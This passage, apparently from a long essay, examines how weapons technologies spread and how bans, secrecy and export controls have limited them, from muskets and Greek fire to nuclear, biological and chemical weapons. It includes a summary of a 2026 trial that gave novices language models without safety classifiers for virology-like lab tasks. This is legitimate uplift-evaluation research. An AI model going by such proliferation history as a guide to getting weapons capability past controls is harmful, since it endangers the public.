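Fighting between tribes had previously been occasional and local, often with few deaths. In the early nineteenth century, northern tribes with muskets began to raid tribes further south that had none. Potatoes, another European import, gave the raiders food that would keep on a long journey. The Musket Wars lasted almost thirty years and by some estimates reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Tribes without muskets faced death, enslavement or flight from their land. Bas and Coe use a bargaining model to argue that the raiders attacked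 partly because they expected their victims to get muskets soon.

Most of the other tribes probably got muskets within a few decades, which is quick compared with Comin and Hobijn's averages. But that was too late for any tribe that its neighbours had already destroyed. If a technology is decisive in war, we can't predict who will survive long enough to get it just from knowing that it would eventually spread to everyone.

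### Weapons that are hard to copy

A musket is useful to anyone who can get powder, shot and some practice. Modern weapons are much harder to adopt, and some have spread slowly even after their designs leaked.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to copy a leading power. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to build its own version of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete. China has had much more information to use in trying to match American stealth fighters, including data that its hackers stole from American contractors. Yet its J-20 entered service with worse engines than the American F-22, which had been flying for about two decades.

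Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. The parts of a modern fighter affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. A slightly hotter engine, for example, can make the aircraft easier to detect or damage a component nearby. Engineers find and solve such problems over years of design and testing, and much of what they learn is tacit, so stolen drawings don't include it. A country copying the fighter also needs specialised materials, machine tools and test facilities, which can be as difficult to develop as the fighter itself.

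China has since fitted the J-20 with Chinese engines and built it in large numbers. The case is better evidence of a long delay than of a permanent barrier. It also involves one of the most complex products people make, so the delay is a poor guide to how long a simple drone or a computer program would take to spread.

According to the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the difficulty of adopting a new way of fighting depends on how much money it requires and how much an armed force must change its organisation. Adoption requires more money when the equipment is expensive and has no civilian use. Organisational change includes changes to the force's training, promotions and idea of its purpose.

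The basic design of aircraft carriers has been public for a century, and rival navies have watched them in action, but few countries can both pay for a carrier and its aircraft and train crews to operate them together. Suicide bombing is cheap, but an established armed group may find it hard to adopt because it conflicts with the group's habits and the expectations of its members and supporters. Horowitz finds that newer groups adopted it more readily, often after learning from groups that already used it.

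On this theory, a rich but rigid organisation can fall behind a poorer one that is willing to reorganise. But the theory is about groups that are free to adopt an innovation if they can manage it, so it doesn't cover how long a determined owner could keep the innovation from others.

### How secrets fail and how they last

The Byzantine Empire kept a weapon secret for centuries. From the late seventh century it used Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water, to destroy enemy ships. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son to refuse every foreign request for it. Bulgarian forces captured a stock of the liquid and the devices for spraying it in 812, but there is no sign that they ever used them. Very few people seem to have known the whole process. The Byzantines eventually lost this knowledge too, and historians still disagree about the exact recipe, although most think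 petroleum was the main ingredient.

A secret is harder to keep when more people are able to give it away. Suppose that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With one holder, the secret has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. With ten, the chance is below 1 per cent. The Byzantine government could restrict Greek fire to a handful of specialists, whereas thousands of British mill workers knew how a spinning machine worked. Real holders aren't independent, since a rival who offers high wages, or a rise in the price of the goods a rival has to trade, tempts all of them at once.

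Britain's export controls also became harder to enforce as the technology changed. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned blog post that summarises Jeremy's article, the technology depended first on individual artisans, then on small teams of specialists and finally on machine tools. Officials who had learned to watch for emigrating craftsmen then had to watch for crates and blueprints. Smugglers could also buy insurance against discovery, according to the post.

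The Bulgarians had Greek fire but lacked the knowledge behind it. Slater was better placed because, although he had no spinning machine, he knew how to build one and could find the wood, iron and craftsmen he needed in Rhode Island. A secret lasts longer when a copier also needs a scarce input, as with nuclear weapons. Encryption software required no scarce input that governments could control.

Nearly all the leaks in this history came from people who emigrated, took bribes, sold guns for furs or published drawings, usually because they could gain by it. Companies and governments that try to withhold AI-made technology will employ people with similar motives, but a group of AI systems might not depend on any such people.

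The record is also biased towards technologies that spread. We know about Greek fire because thousands of people saw it burn, but if a workshop used a secret process and its last owner died without an heir, historians may have nothing to find. There is some bias in the other direction too, because customs files mostly record smugglers who were caught, so successful smuggling is under-recorded. The economists' averages are biased only towards technologies that spread. Fink and colleagues, following earlier studies, mostly chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their figure of 41 years is the average delay for technologies that did spread, and it doesn't show how many never did.

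## Why do only nine states have nuclear weapons?

Eighty-one years after the first nuclear test, nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They had an estimated 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Guns and spinning machines spread despite bans, but most governments, including many that could afford nuclear weapons, still have none.

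In March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might have to deal with as many as 25. In 1975 there were seven, counting India, which had tested a single device. But Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his figures described what might happen if such efforts failed. We can also learn little from them about how many governments wanted the bomb. We therefore can't treat the difference between 25 and nine as a measure of what restriction achieved.

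### When each state got the bomb

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. South Africa made a few and then dismantled them, which leaves nine. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up within a few years. Some dates for a state's first weapon are estimates, since a state can have a weapon long before it tests one, or without ever admitting to a test. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) dates Israel's first weapon to 1967 and Pakistan's to 1990.

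| State | First test or acquisition | Lag behind the United States (years) | Main outside source of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Test, July 1945 | – | British and Canadian partners |
| Soviet Union | Test, August 1949 | 4 | Spying on the American project |
| Britain | Test, October 1952 | 7 | Wartime work with the United States |
| France | Test, February 1960 | 15 | Little |
| China | Test, October 1964 | 19 | Soviet equipment and training |
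| Israel | About 1967, no acknowledged test | 22 | French reactor, plant and design |
| India | Test, May 1974 | 29 | Canadian reactor, sold for peaceful use |
| South Africa | About 1980, no acknowledged test | 35 | Little |
| Pakistan | About 1990, test in May 1998 | 45 | Chinese material, technology and design |
| North Korea | Test, October 2006 | 61 | Pakistani enrichment technology |

Later nuclear states took longer to get the weapons, but they were also mostly poorer and less industrialised than the early ones, so tighter controls were only part of the reason. Most of them used technology that someone had stolen or given away.

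### Secrecy

The United States first tried to protect its lead by keeping information secret. Britain had pooled its research with the American project during the war, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nevertheless barred American officials from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain. The British government decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The law had delayed Britain's bomb by some years and given the country a reason to become self-sufficient.

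The same law came too late to stop the Soviet Union. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, mentions about 3,000 pages of new intelligence. A physicist who joined the Soviet office for atomic espionage after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes, mostly American classified reports. The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of an American one. Historians often estimate that the spies saved Soviet scientists a year or two. The scientists could probably have designed a bomb without help, and they had to wait for uranium in any case.

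By bombing Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States also revealed the most useful secret about nuclear weapons, which was that they work. Any government that started a programme afterwards knew it was spending money on something physically possible.

By the 1960s, American officials wanted to know how much protection secrecy about weapon design still gave. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. It hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. Robert Selden replaced Pipkorn a year later. According to declassified documents quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to find out whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified information. The physicists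 had some computing and technical support from the laboratory. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently considered credible, although the declassified summary is heavily redacted.

Two novice physicists designed a bomb in the 1960s, which is strong evidence that secrecy about basic design could not hold back a country with good universities for long. But they only had to produce a design on paper. They didn't have to make the explosive material, machine the parts or find out what would go wrong in assembly, so their result is weak evidence that a small country could build a bomb. Secrecy about factories may have been more effective. Kroenig notes that designs for uranium enrichment plants are not public either, so a state without help has to work them out for itself.

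### Scarce material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are very hard to make. The useful form of uranium makes up less than 1 per cent of the natural metal and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium is made in reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from highly radioactive fuel. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that made these materials, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

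General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, at first hoped ore would be the chokepoint. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the known supplies of uranium, and Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. But uranium is fairly common, and Soviet miners found enough of it in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. The processing plants turned out to be a better chokepoint than the ore.

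Enriching uranium can be difficult. According to Kroenig, Iraq tried several methods from 1981 to 1991 and spent billions of dollars without getting a weapon. The gas centrifuge is a well-tested machine, but it contains a cylinder that spins at about the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to stop it from crashing.

The scarcity of fissile material also helps outsiders enforce a ban. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, satellites can photograph a large plant, and aircraft can bomb one, as Israel did to Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. None of this is possible with a formula. For the same reason, some people hope advanced chips could play the role of fissile material in controlling AI. Fissile material has become a weaker chokepoint over time, however, because a centrifuge plant needs much less space and electricity than the plants of the 1940s and is easier to hide.

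### What the American monopoly was worth

The shortage of material limited the United States too. Its monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, but according to declassified government figures, it had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Few of its bombers could carry them, and those needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet targets.

In 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill up to 2.7 million people and to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But they concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or seriously hinder its army from advancing into Western Europe.

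The bomb had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and contributed to Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much. It gave the United States less influence over the Soviet Union. While only the United States had the bomb, Stalin's government tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States flew in food and coal and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe and reassured America's allies, but nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have attacked. American leaders did not start a preventive war to keep the monopoly, partly because they doubted they could win one quickly.

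The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence against Ngo's view that sole possession of certain technologies would be decisive. For four years, the United States alone had the most destructive weapon ever made, and it still did not gain control over its rival. But the reasons were specific to the weapon, since each bomb required months of output from huge plants. A four-year monopoly on a decisive technology that consists only of information, and so is easy to copy, could give its owner a much larger advantage.

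### Skill that documents don't convey

A state with a design and enough material still needs people who can build the weapon. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge has been crucial to developing nuclear weapons. Its evidence is the history of how the weapons spread and the recollections of designers.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to be easier to build than it was. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

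MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". A state that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying. They seem right about the work involved, but reinvention might still succeed. Later generations would have better computers, a large published literature and the knowledge that earlier bombs had worked. The Nth Country physicists produced a design on paper with much less. Their success is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since the skills in dispute are mostly those needed after the paper design is finished.

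People with tacit knowledge can also take it to another country. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational, according to Kroenig. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design on the black market, but it had few engineers who could use them, and much of the equipment was still in crates when the government gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

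A programme also needs good organisation. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the things a state needs, along with enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and money. A spy can't steal such an institution, and a dictator who punishes engineers for reporting problems may find it hard to create one.

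### The treaty, inspections and export controls

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, also legally binds most governments not to acquire nuclear weapons. It allows them only to the five states that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament.

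The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that treaty members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency can report suspected violations but cannot use force, so other governments must decide what to do.

Apart from the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, no state has tested a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. But some members have cheated. Iraq accepted inspections at its declared sites and tried to enrich uranium elsewhere, and inspectors learned the extent of this only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In countries that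 agreed, the International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

Countries also used civilian technology to develop weapons. The American programme Atoms for Peace, which began in the 1950s, trained thousands of foreign scientists, some of whom later worked on secret weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which equipment and materials to control.

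It's hard to say how much the treaty itself achieved, because governments that didn't want the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. But a government that would prefer a region without nuclear weapons may still build them if it suspects that a neighbour is. Inspections can reduce that suspicion, so the treaty probably prevented some programmes that secrecy and export controls could not have stopped.

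### Alliances and sanctions

A government has less need for its own bomb if an ally with nuclear weapons promises to defend it. The United States made this promise to West Germany, Japan and South Korea, among others, and could threaten to withdraw it. South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and abandoned it under American pressure. Taiwan also started a programme and abandoned it under American pressure. It closed down a later effort in 1988 after one of its senior nuclear scientists told the CIA about it.

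Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions work mostly by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programs. Counting only the states that were sanctioned, such as Pakistan and North Korea, which both built the bomb anyway, therefore misses most of the effect. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and since then the threat has mostly deterred governments that depended on American trade or protection. The states that started programs anyway were isolated and had little to lose, so sanctions had little chance of stopping them. Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the South Korean and Taiwanese cases.

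His argument is plausible, but a deterred programme leaves little evidence. Unless its archives reveal its motives, a government that never seriously wanted the bomb looks the same in the data as one that wanted it but feared the consequences.

### Governments that helped others

Some states got past these barriers because another government helped them. Kroenig calls this sensitive nuclear assistance, which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the plants that make it. He finds that states that receive it are more likely to get nuclear weapons.

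Israel is the clearest case. In 1958 its nuclear programme consisted of a commission and a small research reactor. By 1965 France had built Israel a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, given it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let its observers attend French tests. By the time American intelligence agencies understood how far the programme had gone, the United States had few ways left to stop it.

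The Soviet Union provided China with parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960. China in turn gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help but got none, and it still has only a basic civilian programme.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of assistance. Suppliers probably preferred recipients that were serious about building a bomb and competent enough to succeed, and such states might eventually have built one without help. By Kroenig's count, six of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 received no sensitive assistance. Even so, the French and Chinese transfers must have saved years of trial and error.

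*Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that states help other countries get nuclear weapons for strategic reasons, not economic ones. Powerful states have the most to lose, because a small country with a bomb is much harder to threaten or invade. States are therefore less likely to help a country they could otherwise dominate. They are more likely to help one that shares an enemy with them. France and Israel shared an enemy in Egypt, and China and Pakistan shared one in India. States are also more likely to help if a superpower cannot easily punish them for it.

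The Soviet transfers to China fit less well, since the Soviet Union was much stronger than China. Soviet leaders wanted to protect China from an American attack. They ended the help when relations broke down, but they couldn't take back the knowledge they had already shared, and China tested its bomb four years later.

Pakistan's own exports are harder to classify. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a European enrichment company, and in the 1970s he took the enrichment company's centrifuge designs to Pakistan. From 1987 to 2002 he and a network of foreign middlemen supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig counts these as transfers by Pakistan, made with Khan's help. When they became public, Khan said on television that he had acted without the government's permission, and the president pardoned him the next day. Many observers doubt that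 he could have shipped so much equipment without the army's knowledge.

If Khan acted for the state, the network is another case of deliberate assistance. If he acted mainly for himself, he was more like the British artisans who took spinning technology abroad, and one employee got past several governments' controls. Either way, even if the leader guards a technology well, it can still spread from a follower that has less reason to guard it.

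### States that could build the bomb and haven't

Many states have no nuclear weapons even though nobody stopped them from building any. Japan, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands have the scientists, industry and money to do so, and Japan also has a large stock of separated plutonium. Specialists call this nuclear latency, meaning that a state could build a weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. Because these states have access to the technology, their restraint is poor evidence that withholding it prevents states from building weapons.

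Other states wanted the bomb and couldn't get it. Iraq and Libya ran programmes for years and failed because of some mixture of bad engineering, outside pressure and, in Iraq's case, bombing and defeat in war. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria that had not yet started operating.

South Korea and Taiwan chose to stop their nuclear weapons programs, but under the threat of losing American protection. Withholding a technology is a different policy from penalizing countries that pursue it, and the threat of penalties probably did more to restrain rich countries.

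South Africa gave up weapons it already had. It had built six when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme to end in 1989. Cuban troops were then leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Some critics also suspect that the white minority government did not want to leave the bombs to its successor. South Africa took the bombs apart, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the public about the programme in 1993. Nobody took the technology away, and some of the country's engineers still knew how to build a bomb.

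Kroenig concludes that a state's ability to get nuclear weapons explains whether it has them better than its desire for them does. This may be true among states that are trying to get them, but it doesn't explain why so many of the most capable states have none. To explain that, we have to look at how much those states want nuclear weapons, which depends on whether they feel threatened, who protects them and what they would lose by building a bomb.

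### Iran, North Korea and the treaty in 2026

Iran has come closest to joining the nine. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons use. The IAEA estimates that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

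Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month and began a longer war on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but negotiations over Iran's nuclear work never properly started. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

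The strikes damaged Iran's plants, but they also left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's nuclear work. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that it could not verify where the highly enriched uranium was, or conclude that none had gone to other uses, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This doesn't mean that Iran is building a bomb, but the IAEA would be less likely to notice if it were.

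Iran may also leave the treaty. A bill to do so is before its parliament, and Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a lawmaker who supports it. He says that membership did not protect Iran's nuclear sites from attack, but that its policy of not seeking nuclear weapons is unchanged. Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026) reports that on 23 November the head of the parliament's security committee said members were ready to pass the bill urgently if Iran's leaders decided to withdraw.

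North Korea is making more weapons. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009 and relies on satellite images. These show that by late October 2026 North Korea had finished the outside of another extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, calls the country's status as a nuclear power "absolute".

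Sanctions have clearly not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme, and outside estimates of its arsenal differ by more than a factor of two. The Cipher Brief's *That Other Nuclear Nightmare* cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of 50 warheads, with material for up to 40 more. KBS World's *Jumlah Nuklir Korut Terus Meningkat, Diperkirakan Mencapai 400 Unit pada 2040* (2025) reports that a researcher at a South Korean defence institute put the number at 127 to 150 in November 2025.

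The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, held in New York in April and May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026) concludes more narrowly in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. The treaty remains in force, and the many delegations that praised it in New York have not tried to leave.

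Some American allies have discussed whether they can still rely on American protection. In 2023 Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. In polls, large majorities of South Koreans support the idea. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should consider options related to nuclear weapons.

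South Korea officially plans only to build submarines with nuclear engines, which are not nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed to this in November 2025. But fuel on a submarine can go uninspected for long periods, and the head of the IAEA wants an "ironclad guarantee" that none of it will go to other uses, according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*. These allies have had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons for decades, so if they built them now, it would be because they had lost confidence in the United States, not because efforts to keep the technology from them had failed.

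### How much restriction achieved

The nine states that followed the United States got the bomb an average of about 26 years after it did, compared with Comin and Hobijn's average of 45 years for ordinary technologies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their average includes many poor countries that adopted late, while the nuclear average covers only states determined enough to succeed. But it suggests that nuclear weapons are unusual in how few states have ever got them, rather than in how long those states had to wait.

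Restriction partly explains the small number. Scarce material, a lack of tacit knowledge and suppliers' refusal to help stopped or delayed Egypt, Iraq and Libya. Alliances and the threat of sanctions gave richer states reasons not to try to build weapons. Force has also worked in some places. Israel has been the only nuclear power in the Middle East for almost sixty years, but it has bombed sites in three countries to stay the only one, and the attacks on Iran may yet persuade its leaders that they need a bomb.

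The United States had the most at stake in keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union, and it had the least success there. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the first American test, before there was a treaty or an inspectorate. It would have been hard to stop with either, because it had first-rate physicists, its own uranium, spies inside the American project and a government willing to spend whatever the bomb cost. It also did not depend on American trade or protection, so the United States had little to threaten it with short of war.

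## How well have limits on biological weapons, chemical weapons and dangerous software held?

Nuclear weapons require scarce material and plants that are costly and hard to hide. Other dangerous technologies are harder to restrict because vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as biological weapons plants, ordinary industry uses many of the ingredients of chemical weapons, and writing a program takes only a computer. Dangerous software did spread widely, but few states are known to have built biological weapons, and most states that had chemical weapons have destroyed them. This suggests that scarce material is not the only thing that has kept nuclear weapons rare.

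### The biological weapons ban and the Soviet programme

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. They can exchange information and complain to the UN Security Council, but the convention has no formal system for checking compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Checking is hard partly because any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make such weapons, and because weighing and sealing, which help inspectors track uranium, are of little use for organisms that multiply.

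The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation with about 40 facilities. About half the staff worked on weapons and half on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Biopreparat*. The defence, agriculture and health ministries had their own laboratories. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (US House of Representatives, 2014), the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50 facilities and a large testing site.

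Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak near a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. They learned much more when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. In September 1992, Russia admitted that it had violated the convention until that March and agreed to open its laboratories to American inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992).

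Much about the Soviet biological weapons programme remains unknown. Most of the scientists who later described it came from Biopreparat, and even Biopreparat's managers did not know why Soviet leaders had ordered the work. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a 900-page study that could not establish which countries the targets were. The study did conclude that the Soviet Union never completed a system for delivering the weapons by intercontinental missile.

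Governments spent years drafting a protocol to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001, claiming that it would not improve compliance and could harm American security and business, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Verification was still under negotiation when members met in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they also disagreed about trade. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful uses, while others want to keep their right to restrict transfers that could help someone make a weapon.

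The convention therefore didn't stop a powerful government that was willing to cheat. It also isn't the only reason countries don't have biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from making a cheaper weapon acceptable.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failure

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose leader wanted to hasten the apocalypse, had the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological work had a veterinary degree and had done doctoral studies in virology. Yet Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that the group's attempts to spread disease in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993 apparently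 harmed nobody, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves.

The most likely explanation is that the group never had a dangerous organism. Its members avoided legitimate suppliers because they feared the police could trace a purchase, so ordinary record-keeping may have hindered them somewhat. Bleek thinks several other mistakes would have defeated them anyway. The police contributed little to the group's failure. They took samples in 1993 after neighbours complained of a smell, but nobody tested them until after the group's best-known attack.

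On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study based on interviews with senior members of the group. He says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while chemical work was more familiar to trained chemists.

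One eccentric group's failure is a weak basis for a general rule. Bleek attributes it as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the work, and warns that another group might be more competent. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 may be an example of what a skilled person can do. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist with decades of experience with the bacterium, but he died before any trial and some experts doubt the conclusion.

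### Skill, management and secrecy

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that biological weapons are harder to make than many people assume. Even for a motivated government or terrorist group, she writes, the work is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend. Her evidence comes from archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She attributes the difficulty partly to tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi do for nuclear weapons, and partly to organisation. Scientists learn much of what they need from one another, so their progress depends on whether managers let teams meet, exchange results and stay together.

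In an earlier article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert weapons programmes struggle most because hiding the work also limits how much knowledge the people doing it can share. If she is right, a ban can hinder a cheating government even without inspectors, because the government has to hide its programme and hiding it slows the science.

It is hard to tell how much of any failure this explains. Aum Shinrikyo was secretive, but it was also impatient and careless, and the Soviet Union made weapons despite its secrecy. New technology might also replace some of the skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted this in a January 2024 George Mason University podcast, arguing that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

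### A trial of AI assistance

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI systems could help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and the 77 people in one group could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests.

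For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Staff gave them safety training and a short course on language models, but no help with the science.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

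The trial could also have missed a substantial benefit because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with language models and 18.8 per cent without. Given the lower rate they observed in the internet group, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with language models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the assistance may have reduced success, but the model gives a probability of about 85 per cent that it helped. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

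Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with language models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to show than to describe.

The trial is mixed evidence for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. Very few novices finished the central tasks, with or without AI. But more than half of those who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. Some tacit knowledge may be easier to learn from videos and practice than specialists think.

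This evidence doesn't show what models of late 2026 can do, because they are newer than those in the trial and people have had more practice using AI models. A trained biologist might also gain more than a novice, because she can notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the participants didn't have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or carry out the whole process as one project. We therefore can't infer from the trial how many people could make a dangerous virus, with or without AI.

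### Giving up chemical weapons

Governments agreed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Since it took effect in 1997, members have had to destroy any chemical weapons they hold and may not make new ones, as Chemistry World's *World’s declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job* explains. Unlike the biological convention, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors count a state's stockpile and stay at the destruction plant until the work is finished, watching by camera and checking records.

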